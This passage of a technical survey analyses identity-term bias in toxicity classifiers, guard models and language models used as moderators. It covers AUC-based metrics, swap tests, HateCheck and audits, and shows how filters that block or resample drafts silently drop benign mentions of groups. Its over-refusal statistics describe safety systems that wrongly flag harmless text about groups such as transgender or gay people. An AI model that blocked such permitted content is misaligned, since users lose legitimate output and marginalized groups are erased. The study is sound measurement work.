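Error rates describe a classifier at one threshold, and many operators choose their own. A standard alternative is the AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms), which is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random benign one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(D^-,D^+)=P\big(f(x^-)<f(x^+)\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(f(x^-)=f(x^+)\big)$$

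Here $x^-$ is a benign text from the set $D^-$ and $x^+$ is a harmful text from $D^+$. A value of 1 means some threshold separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 is chance level.

Borkan and colleagues calculate three AUCs for each group by varying where the benign and harmful texts come from. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive". "Positive" means toxic, and the background is all text outside the group's own. The counts for the invented filter record only whether a text was flagged, so each AUC reduces to $1-(\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{Miss})/2$.

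| Measure | Benign texts | Harmful texts | Invented filter | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | With the name | With the name | 0.89 | Confusion within the group's texts |
| BPSN AUC | With the name | Without it | 0.84 | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC | Without it | With the name | 0.94 | Misses for the group |

The ordinary AUC for texts without the name is also about 0.89. The filter therefore appears to work equally well on both sets of texts when measured by Subgroup AUC alone, and only BPSN AUC shows the extra false positives.

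The first public version of Perspective is a more extreme case. On template sentences with the word "homosexual", it had a Subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It distinguished toxic sentences containing the word from harmless ones very well, but the harmless ones scored higher than toxic sentences without the word more often than not. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) explains that Subgroup AUC can be high even if all benign mentions get high scores, as long as toxic mentions score higher still. Subgroup AUC is a fair measure only for an operator who can set a separate threshold for each group.

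Pinned AUC, an earlier attempt to fix this, mixed a group's texts with an equal number from the whole collection. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) tested it by deleting half of the benign sentences with "gay" from a balanced test set. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which would suggest less bias, even though the classifier hadn't changed. Like the flag rate, pinned AUC depends on the share of toxic texts. The three separate AUCs avoid this problem because each compares one set of benign texts with one set of harmful texts.

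All three can still miss a shift in scores that doesn't put any benign text above a harmful one. For this *Nuanced Metrics* adds the average equality gap, which compares benign texts with benign texts (and, in a second version, harmful with harmful):

$$\mathrm{AEG}^-=\tfrac12-P\big(f(x^-_{\text{background}})>f(x^-_{\text{group}})\big)$$

The average equality gap is 0 if neither set tends to score higher and 0.5 if the group's texts always score higher. In one simulated example, all three AUCs were at least 0.99 while the gap was 0.42, meaning a benign text about the group outscored another benign text 92% of the time. The gap measures how often one score is higher but not by how much, so a shift of 0.01 in the scores can produce the same value as a shift of 0.3.

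### Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face shifts in their data, includes a widely used test built from the Civil Comments data. It has about 450,000 comments and eight identities. Each identity gives two groups, its toxic and its benign comments, and the score is the lowest accuracy among the resulting 16 groups:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g,\,y}\;P\big(\hat y=y\mid \text{comment mentions } g,\ \text{label } y\big)$$

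where $\hat y$ is the classifier's decision. The groups overlap, and comments that mention no identity belong to none of them. By this rule the invented filter scores 88%, its accuracy on benign texts with the name. If texts without the name counted too, it would score 80%, because it misses a fifth of the harmful ones.

A standard language model trained on these comments reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on its worst group. The weak spot that *WILDS* cites is toxic comments about "other religions". Errors there are toxic comments that the model failed to flag, so the shortcut may not be the cause. Toxic comments are a minority in the data, and giving them more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% without using any information about identities.

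*WILDS* also breaks down the results of a model trained to balance its errors on toxic and benign comments. The toxic shares in the table below come from the paper's counts of test comments.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share | Accuracy on benign comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
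| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The model wrongly flags 28% of benign comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. Except for one swapped pair, the groups with a larger share of toxic comments also have higher false positive rates, as we would expect if the model had learned to weight identity terms by how often comments mentioning them are toxic. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in the table, is about 69% and comes from toxic comments that mention Christians. Eliminating every false positive on comments that mention Black people would therefore leave it unchanged.

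The table doesn't prove there is a shortcut either. Identities that attract more abuse may also come up in more heated discussions, where even benign comments are harder to judge. Annotators may also disagree more about some groups than others, and if so, equal accuracy would not be a reasonable target.

Worst-group accuracy is still used, for instance in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026). A ranking of training methods by this measure may not hold on another data set. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the method that ranked best on one image benchmark ranked second worst on another.

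### Swap tests

A swap test removes differences in topic and tone by comparing a text with copies of itself that name other groups. Garg and colleagues call the average change in score the counterfactual token fairness gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x)=\frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x'\in\Phi(x)}\left|f(x)-f(x')\right|$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the set of altered copies of the text $x$. They averaged this over comments of at most ten words, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. Their ordinary toxicity classifier had a gap of 0.140 on benign comments, so changing the name moved the score by 14 points out of 100 on average.

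A swap test can also measure how often a decision changes. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested language models that grade call-centre staff. They reported the counterfactual flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the yes-or-no judgment changes, and the mean absolute score difference, which is the average size of the change in score.

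Suppose the operator of the invented filter takes the 1,000 benign texts that name the group and replaces that name with another group's. The filter stops flagging 85 of the 120 texts it had flagged and starts flagging 15 others. That is 100 changed decisions, a flip rate of 10%, and the false positive rate drops from 12% to 5%. So 7 of the 9 points in the original gap come from the choice of name. The other 2 could come from the rest of the wording or from the second name, which may also raise scores.

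These conclusions hold only if the right answer is the same for both versions. For some sentences it isn't, such as "That's so gay" and the joke about money in the last section. If 50 of the 1,000 texts became harmful with the new name, a perfect classifier would have a flip rate of 5%. A classifier with a flip rate of zero would score better on this test, even though it would get one version of each of those 50 pairs wrong.

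Garg and colleagues therefore report results for benign and toxic comments separately. Their classifier's gap on toxic comments was 0.241, some of which may be a correct response to a change in meaning. A swap can change the meaning of even a benign comment, for example by turning "black power" into the white supremacist slogan "white power".

Other swaps produce sentences that nobody would write. A program that replaces "black" with "Muslim" will also turn "black coffee" into "Muslim coffee". "Christians go to church" needs two changes to become "Jews go to temple", and a test that changes only the name also measures the effect of an odd sentence. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to write the altered versions, so the test depends on how well that model writes them. The person running the test still has to decide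 which differences in the results count as unfair.

Testers can avoid most of these problems with templates such as "I am a … person", where any group can fill the blank, but these sentences are less realistic. *Nuanced Metrics* found more bias in Perspective, and more variation between groups, on real comments than on template sentences.

### Hand-written functional tests

*HateCheck* uses a method from software testing in which each test checks one thing a program should be able to do. Its designers chose which abilities to test based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that mostly monitor and report online hate. The 29 tests contain 3,728 short cases. Eighteen tests use hateful text, and the other eleven use benign text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each case, and the designers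 removed those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with other cases from the same templates.

The most useful tests for the identity-term shortcut are neutral and positive statements about a group. They contain nothing hostile, so a flag is hard to explain by anything other than the group's name. In December 2020, Perspective's "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5, correctly classified 84% of the neutral statements but only 54% of the positive ones. Yet its accuracy on template cases was between 79.6% and 80.8% for each of the seven groups in the suite. Comparing the groups would have revealed almost nothing about the shortcut, because the classifier had similar error rates for all of them.

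Another commercial classifier, SiftNinja, got every neutral and positive statement right but caught only 9% of the hateful cases. Results on benign tests therefore mean little without the results on hateful ones.

A failed test is good evidence of a weakness, but a passed test shows only that the classifier can handle a few hundred simple sentences. The results also don't show how often an error will occur in practice, because the suite's mix of sentences doesn't match that of real text. Some tests are also hard to translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

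### Choosing a measure for a filter or a reward model

Garg and colleagues also trained a "blind" classifier, for which every group name on a list is replaced with the same placeholder. Swapping one listed name for another can't change its input, so its swap gap is exactly zero, compared with 0.140 for the ordinary classifier. But it did worse on the average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments caught, which rose from 0.082 to 0.114.

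The individual scores help explain the conflict. The blind classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.61, down from 0.98, and "Some people are straight" also at 0.61, up from 0.02. The placeholder by itself scored 0.54. The classifier no longer distinguished between the listed groups, but it still treated a mention of any of them as a sign of toxicity. Groups can also differ in how often a comment is toxic only because of whom it names, and a classifier that can't read the name will miss more of those comments.

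For a filter, the error rates matter more than the swap gap. A user whose harmless sentence is removed is no better off if the filter would also remove the same sentence about another group. The operator should compare false positive and miss rates at the threshold in use, on text like what the filter will handle, including text that names no group. The flip rate can then help check whether the group's name is responsible.

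A reward model needs a different measure because it has no threshold and training responds to any difference in reward. Suppose a safety classifier scores benign texts that name a group at 0.3 and other benign texts at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags neither, and the gap in false positive rates is zero. But a developer who uses the same score as a penalty in training will push the generator away from naming the group. The measure should therefore be the average signed difference in score between answers that differ only in the name. The comparison should include answers that name no group, as the blind classifier shows.

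With a reward model trained on comparisons, the name should change only in the answer, because rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. If the prompt has to change as well, the solution is to compare the leads of one answer over another. For a prompt $p$ with answers $a$ and $b$, and their swapped versions $p'$, $a'$ and $b'$, the effect of the name is

$$\big[r(p,a)-r(p,b)\big]-\big[r(p',a')-r(p',b')\big].$$

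Suppose a careful answer about Christians scores 2 points higher than an evasive one, but only 0.5 points higher when the question and both answers are about Muslims. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that annotators prefer the careful answer falls from 88% to 62%. If the right answer is otherwise the same, training will reward careful answers about Muslims less than those about Christians.

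## How strongly today's classifiers show the shortcut

Researchers have audited three kinds of classifier for reactions to group names: commercial moderation services, guard models, and general-purpose language models prompted to act as moderators. The reaction was still easy to find in commercial services in 2024. It has nearly disappeared in the newest language models on short, plain sentences. The evidence on guard models is harder to interpret, because the largest audit selected its texts in a way that distorts comparisons between groups.

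### Early audits

*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* examined 1,984 tweets that mentioned an identity, drawn from each US House member's latest 200 tweets as of May 2018. Perspective labelled 10.3% of them toxic, including "When bias drives discipline, black girls miss out on the chance to learn" and a tweet commemorating the victims of the Holocaust. A small network that the researchers trained flagged 6.9%. The published counts imply that only about 59 tweets were flagged by both classifiers.

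The tweets that only Perspective flagged often dealt with injustice or violence, so words like "terrorism" may have raised the score as much as the group's name did. The network's errors are clearer evidence of the shortcut because they included good wishes for Ramadan and Transgender Day of Visibility. The study gives no flag rate for tweets that mention no identity, so the 10.3% has no baseline.

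A few years later, Twitter audited the model it used to keep borderline abusive English tweets from being recommended to people who didn't follow the author. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) collected the tweets that the model had wrongly flagged and trained a simple word-based classifier to predict which tweets those were, rather than starting from a list of groups. The 350 most predictive words, out of 6,313, included "gay", "muslim", "jewish", "trans", "black" and "white", as well as "trump", "republican", "abortion" and many sexual terms. Twitter's model had apparently learned to treat words from many heated topics, including group names, as signs of abuse.

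Twitter's sampling probably made this worse. Some training tweets were chosen because the existing model scored them highly or users were likely to report them, so harmless uses of these words were underrepresented. Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the affected words and retrained the model. BPSN AUC, a measure on which low values suggest false positives for a group, rose for some words and fell for others. The gap between the best and worst words narrowed only from 0.317 to 0.264. Neither the amount of added data nor its abusive share correlated significantly with which words improved. Adding benign examples had cut the measured bias by 29% in the Wikipedia experiment, but on a live platform the benefit was small and unpredictable.

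### Commercial moderation services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. They ran a swap test with 34 terms for marginalized groups, each paired with a term for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". The test sentences came from templates and from HateXplain, a collection of human-written posts labelled for hate speech.

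The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 past a threshold of 0.5. The average for the broader LGBTQ+ label was only 0.05. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews, while OpenAI's showed the smallest differences overall. In most tests, terms for Latino people scored lower than the equivalent terms for white people. Scores changed more on benign text than on hateful text, where other words had already pushed them close to the maximum.

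These figures understate the effect of a name when its replacement also raises the score. On average across the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, and "Being female is fun" scored 0.16. The first two differ by only 0.06, but the names of both religions seem to raise the score, so swapping one for the other hides most of the effect.

Hartmann and colleagues investigated the causes of the false positives with SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution by masking words and recording how the score changes. Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and sorted them by apparent cause. Neutral sentences in which the group's name alone drove the score made up 27% of the sample for Microsoft, 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google, 15% for OpenAI and 6% for Perspective. Many of the rest contained slurs used harmlessly, replies to hate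 speech, or descriptions of hateful events. In 2% to 13% of cases, depending on the service, the researchers disagreed with the data set's label and judged the text hateful.

In this sample, the group's name alone accounts for at most about a quarter of a service's false positives. The share could be higher on an ordinary website, because the sample came from two collections built to contain hate speech, and everyday text contains fewer hostile words that could trigger a classifier.

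The audit's most extreme result, false positive rates of up to 99% for Google's service on texts about Jewish and disabled people, probably has a different cause. Hartmann and colleagues took 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them benign, from ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written statements about groups, many of them hateful without any slur or insult. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. But when they swapped Muslim terms for Christian ones, they did not find the large effect that Google's error rates had led them to expect.

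A possible explanation is that Google's service scores topics, including "Religion & belief" and "Health", as well as abuse. The audit used the highest score among the categories it treated as relevant. If those two were included, a neutral sentence about Judaism would be flagged for being about religion, and replacing "Jewish" with "Christian" would change its score little. An operator who blocked text based on that score would still silence harmless speech, but the cause would be the choice of category.

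The ranking of groups also depends on the test set. OpenAI's service was worst at separating toxic from benign comments for LGBTQ people on Civil Comments (pinned AUC of 72%), but best for them on HateXplain (95%). Anyone who says a service is more biased against one group than another therefore needs to name the test set.

Services also differ in how much a hostile sentence's score depends on the group it targets. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated 958,500 hateful sentences from a fixed pattern. Each began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and added a hateful phrase and sometimes a call for harm. They scored the sentences with Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

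The average score ranged from 0.943 for Mistral's service to 0.514 for Perspective. Across the seven systems, sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.822 and those about race 0.786, compared with 0.557 for education level and 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Much of this difference is legitimate under a hate speech policy, because education and hobbies are not protected characteristics, but it would not be under a toxicity policy. The prompts for the general-purpose models deliberately left hate speech undefined.

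The averages also mix incompatible scales. Some numbers are a service's confidence, Perspective's is a toxicity score, and the others are ratings that a language model gave when prompted. A gap of 0.4 between two systems therefore doesn't show how often they would make different decisions. The sentences ranged from general insults to explicit calls for harm, so a good scorer should give them widely different scores. Fasching and Lelkes, however, treat the wide spread of scores from OpenAI's service as a sign of inconsistency.

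About 380,000 more sentences were neutral or positive, and these test more directly how the classifiers react to words. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences like "All [slur] are great people". Other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Many policies forbid slurs in any context, so this result reflects how each system handles slurs more than how it treats neutral names.

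### Guard models on web text

Stranisci and colleagues, whose measurements of agreement between three guard models appeared earlier, also compared how often those guards flag sentences about different people. They took the sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also tested four filters of the kind developers use to clean training data. Two were word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and one of sexual vocabulary (Shutterstock), and two were classifiers, HateBERT and the toxicity classifier from the Dolma collection. The table shows the percentage of sentences flagged.

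| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |
| Sexual word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |

All three guards flag sentences about transgender people at least roughly one and a half times as often as sentences about cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters and guards systematically erase mentions of marginalized groups. The gaps are large and statistically solid, but several features of the study's design make their cause unclear.

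The most serious problem is that these rates cover only 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so harmless mentions that passed every filter are missing. The guards called only between 1.5% and 4.2% of sentences unsafe in a separate set of 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged. The 38.1% in the table is therefore far from the share of all web sentences about transgender people that Llama Guard would block.

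The way sentences were selected also distorts the filters' measured flag rates. A sentence that the sexual word list flags is in the sample even if no other filter flags it. If most of a group's sentences enter the sample this way, the other filters will appear to flag that group rarely. This could hide a gap in the Dolma classifier, which seems to flag sentences about transgender and cisgender people at similar rates.

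Sexual content could also explain the guards' gaps, because guards have policies against it and the word list flags 76.8% of the transgender sentences but only 48.5% of the cisgender ones. Suppose a guard flags 70% of sentences with a listed word and 20% of those without, regardless of the group mentioned. It would flag 58% of the transgender sentences and 44% of the cisgender ones. That 14-point gap is over half the size of Qwen3Guard's.

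For Llama Guard, the same reasoning shows that the listed words can't explain the whole gap between the two groups. If it flagged only sentences with a listed word, and at the same rate for both groups, that rate would have to be 44% to match its overall 21.5% for cisgender people. This would give 34% for transgender people, but the observed rate is 38.1%. The remaining four points could come from the shortcut or from more explicit material in the sentences about transgender people.

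Controlling for the word list would remove part of the effect under study because, as Stranisci and colleagues point out, such lists also suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people and harmless uses of identity terms. In their data, the word list flags 66.9% of sentences about non-binary people, but Llama Guard flags 18.9% and MD-Judge 23.8%, both lower than their rates for men.

The audit counts people's names as well as identity terms. Software picked out the names and looked up each person's gender and country of birth in Wikidata, a public database. A sentence that names a famous woman can therefore count as a mention of a woman even if it contains no word for a group. The Qwen3Guard figures count its "controversial" label as unsafe, which corresponds to its strict mode.

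The regional results need even more caution. Llama Guard flags 95.9% of sentences about Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions, the largest gap in the audit. The sexual word list flags 99.3% of the same sentences, so nearly all of them must contain sexual vocabulary, and adult advertising is a likely source. The Dolma classifier flags only 8.1% of them. Some regional samples are also small. The percentages for Eastern Europe are consistent with as few as 63 sentences. The error margins treat every sentence as independent, even though one web page can supply many similar ones.

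Human judgments give only limited evidence of which flags were wrong. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics undergraduates to read 500 sentences, and the annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that guards flagged. But the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which filters and guards disagreed, where errors are more likely. The two annotators also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.46).

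Their task also differed from a guard's. They weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, and some of their reasons have nothing to do with whether it breaks a policy. For example, they recommended keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it would make sex workers less visible. All three guards flagged it, which is correct under a policy that bans sexual solicitation. The 91.3% is evidence that guards remove text many people would tolerate, but it can't be used as a false positive rate, and it doesn't show whether flags on transgender people are wrong more often than flags on others.

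Guard models look better in tests with existing labels. In Hu's *Safety-Flag*, the four guards wrongly flagged between 3.8% (ShieldGemma) and 18.7% (Aegis) of harmless texts, compared with an average of 32.9% for six general-purpose models. But Hu does not break the results down by group, and Stranisci and colleagues, who do, lack reliable labels. Neither study can therefore show how often a guard wrongly flags harmless sentences about transgender people.

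### General-purpose models as moderators

One result in Hu's appendix comes close to testing for the shortcut. One of the seven test sets, ToxiGen, consists entirely of statements about groups, which people had rated for toxicity. Hu used 100 harmless and 100 toxic statements from it. The table compares each model's error rates on these statements, in percent, with its averages over all seven sets.

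| Model | False positives, all sets | Misses, all sets | False positives, ToxiGen | Misses, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 8 | 94 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 10 | 61 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 8 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19 | 9 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 26 | 12 | 28 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 54 | 1 | 72 |

A model that relied heavily on group names should have far more false positives on ToxiGen than elsewhere. Mistral-7B's false positive rate is 21 points higher on ToxiGen. Llama's rate is also higher, but Llama flags nearly everything. Gemma's difference is within the margin of error for 100 texts, and the two Qwen models and OLMo show no increase. Even Mistral's result may have another explanation, because the harmless statements in ToxiGen are about sensitive subjects. For example, Llama and Mistral both flagged a statement that describes coming out to one's parents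 as hard but freeing, though it names no group.

Much of Llama's 85% comes from the format of the question. Hu asked each model to choose between (A), flag, and (B), do not flag. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones, Llama's false positive rate was 97%. Swapping the two letters lowered it to 33%, and rewording the policy while keeping the letters the same lowered it to 49%. If (A) always means "flag", a preference for answering (A) looks the same as excessive caution, and it affects texts whether or not they mention a group.

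This matters for the benchmark's most striking comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version that DeepSeek trained to reason before it answers. The distilled model's false positive rate was 16.5%, against 85% for the original, while its miss rate was 21%, against 8%. The sum of the two error rates fell from about 93 points to 37, a large net improvement. But Hu swapped the answer letters for only four models, and the distilled one wasn't among them. Some of the improvement may come from overcoming a preference for the first answer, which is useful but tells us little about how the model handles group names.

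The most recent audit isolates the name. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four inexpensive language models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They ran all of *HateCheck* and then concentrated on 421 sentence templates that exist in identical form for seven groups. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. For each group they calculated its excess error, which is its error rate minus the average for the other six groups on the same templates:

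$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 otherwise.

Over the full *HateCheck* suite, false positives seemed more common for some groups than others. Wang and Song traced this to reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. On benign templates, the differences between groups largely disappeared. An ordinary comparison of error rates would have counted the effect of these slurs as bias against the groups themselves.

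Comparing the seven groups with one another can't reveal an increase in errors that affects them all equally, as the "blind" classifier in the last section showed. But the models' high overall accuracy limits how large such an increase could be. Every model had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and benign cases it got right) of at least 95.3%, so its false positive rate and miss rate over the whole suite add up to at most 9.4 percentage points. In 2020, by comparison, Perspective wrongly flagged 46% of the suite's positive statements about groups.

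That is a real improvement, though only on short, simple sentences. The suite has also been public since 2020, so it may have been in the models' training data.

### Have stronger models outgrown the shortcut, or traded it for misses?

Classifiers may have improved on benign mentions because better models use the meaning of the whole sentence instead of relying on the identity term as a clue. A more pessimistic explanation is that developers have made classifiers less sensitive, so they miss more hate speech, especially implicit hate, which expresses hostility without slurs or insults.

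A classifier that flags every mention of a group also catches implicit hate that names its target, even if it doesn't use the meaning of the statement. Llama missed only 1% of the toxic ToxiGen statements, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. When a developer removes the shortcut, the classifier has to rely on what the sentence means, and a weak model may then miss toxic statements it used to flag only because they named a group.

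Several systems fit this description. OLMo wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ToxiGen statements and missed 72% of the toxic ones, including one in favor of barring disabled children from public schools. Perspective showed a similar pattern of errors in *Lost in Moderation*. The table shows, in percentages, how the errors of all five services differed between ToxiGen, where hate is mostly implicit, and HateXplain, where it is mostly explicit.

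| Service | False positives, ToxiGen | Misses, ToxiGen | False positives, HateXplain | Misses, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Google | 39.1 | 35.5 | 76.8 | 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 | 63.9 | 61.2 | 10.3 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 | 33.2 | 41.1 | 8.9 |
| Perspective | 1.2 | 75.4 | 42.3 | 20.6 |

The same Perspective model flags too little of the toxic text in ToxiGen and too much of the benign text in HateXplain, probably because it responds to offensive vocabulary, which is rare in ToxiGen and common in HateXplain, even in posts labelled benign. OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen may be higher than the reported figure. Hartmann and colleagues also report an accuracy of 70.3% for that test, which on a balanced set with 5.6% false positives implies a miss rate of about 54%.

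Part of the trade-off depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, so it usually scored toxic statements higher than harmless ones, but most of the toxic statements still scored below the cut-off.

Some systems do better on both errors at once, so the two are not a pure trade-off. On Hu's test sets, excluding the one about everyday morality, WildGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% of harmless texts and missed 10.9% of harmful ones, compared with averages of 32.9% and 18.2% for general-purpose models. WildGuard's training data overlapped with one of the test sets, which somewhat inflates its results. Size also helps. Qwen2.5-32B missed 5% of the toxic ToxiGen statements, compared with 28% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, while its false positive rate was only 7 points higher.

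Other capable models still miss harmful text at a higher rate than they wrongly flag harmless text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had a false positive rate of 5.7% and a miss rate of 24.9% over the seven sets, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini had 9.7% and 19.4%. Both separate harmful from harmless text better than most of the small open models. The balance between false positives and misses is separate from how accurately a model interprets a sentence, and a developer can change it.

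Wang and Song found that group names still changed the decisions of the models they tested, but on hateful sentences, which complicates the optimistic reading. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 let "Women are just so sickening" pass but flagged the same sentence about every other group. This effect also counts as the shortcut, even though the group name makes a flag less likely here.

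Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, yet cited protected status when the same words targeted another group. The personal interpretation is at least arguable for "I really can't stand women like you", but not for "Women are just so sickening". Wang and Song acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, but the decisions show the same inconsistency.

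Adding *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. In one model, adding it reduced detection of hate against immigrants, whom the definition leaves out. An operator therefore can't count on a clearer policy to fix uneven treatment, and an incomplete policy can make it worse.

On balance, the optimistic reading is right about harmless, plainly worded mentions, at least for recent general-purpose models. Individual systems and anyone who sets a threshold do face the trade-off, but Qwen and WildGuard show that it can be eased. To decide between the two readings for the newest models, we would need to test them on both implicit hate and harmless statements about the same groups, with results for each group. That test is still missing. *HateCheck* is mostly explicit, Hu's ToxiGen results cover older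 models, and none of these audits includes the largest models of 2026.

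## What happens when the classifier blocks outputs

An audit counts a classifier's mistakes one text at a time. When a product uses the classifier to filter a language model's outputs, a false positive withholds something the user asked for. The amount withheld depends as much on what the system does after a flag as on the classifier's error rate.

### From a score to a missing passage

Suppose a user asks for a bedtime story about a girl with two mothers. The language model writes a harmless passage containing the word "lesbian", and the filter scores it 0.6. The filter's threshold is 0.5, so it flags the passage, which would have scored 0.3 without that word. The system can then delete the passage, show a refusal message instead, or have the model write another passage and score that one.

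When a system deletes or refuses an output, the user can see that something was blocked. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI's early filter for GPT-3 classified every output as safe, sensitive or unsafe. It gave an unsafe warning for a positive text that contained the word "lesbian", so the error was visible. If the system resamples instead, the user gets a complete story and can't tell that an earlier draft was blocked, even if the second draft passed because it left the word out.

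The effect of resampling on a single passage can be small. The invented filter from the section on measurement wrongly flags 12% of benign texts with a group's name and 3% of benign texts without it. If half of all drafts name the group and the system resamples until one passes, the share of delivered passages that name it is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.88}{0.5\times 0.88+0.5\times 0.97}\approx 47.6\%.$$

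Many products show text while the model is still writing, so the filter has to score unfinished text. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that reads the generator's internal state and updates its risk scores every token (a word or piece of a word) or every few tokens. When a score crosses its threshold, the application can log the event, cut the answer off or steer what follows. Of the unsafe responses that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. Stopping early keeps abuse off the screen, but if a paragraph opens by quoting an insult, the filter may cut it off before the model writes the sentence condemning the insult.

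### Keeping the lowest-scoring draft

Some systems generate several drafts and keep the one with the lowest score, as Welbl and colleagues' system did when no draft passed. With this method, a difference in scores can determine which draft is kept even if every draft scores far below the usual threshold.

Suppose half of the drafts name a group and, as in the earlier reward example, those drafts score 0.3 while the others score 0.1. The system delivers a story that names the group only if all four drafts do, which happens with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%. Without the filter, the probability would be 50%.

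In practice, the scores of drafts with and without the name overlap, which weakens the effect. If drafts without the name score from 0 to 0.2 with equal probability, and drafts with it score from 0 to 0.4, the share of delivered stories that name the group falls from 50% to 34%. Generating more drafts would not lower the share below a third, because drafts without the name are twice as common among the lowest scores.

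The loss also depends on what the user asked for. If the request mentions two mothers and 95% of drafts include them, 81% of the delivered stories still include them, even with the fully separated scores in the first example. The rule changes the stories most when the user didn't specify the characters, and those users have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### How errors add up over a long story

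Now let the filter check a story passage by passage and stop it at the first flag. Suppose the false positive rate is 2% for harmless passages in general and 6% for harmless passages that name a group. If the errors are independent, the chance of an interruption within $n$ passages is

$$1-(1-\mathrm{FPR})^n.$$

| Passages | Interrupted, at 2% per passage | Interrupted, at 6% per passage |
|---|---|---|
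| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 20 | 33% | 71% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.8% |

As the story gets longer, the relative gap in the chance of finishing it widens, from 67% against 29% at 20 passages to 13% against 0.2% at 100. The ratio between the two columns shrinks from 3 to about 1.1, but this does not mean that outcomes become more equal.

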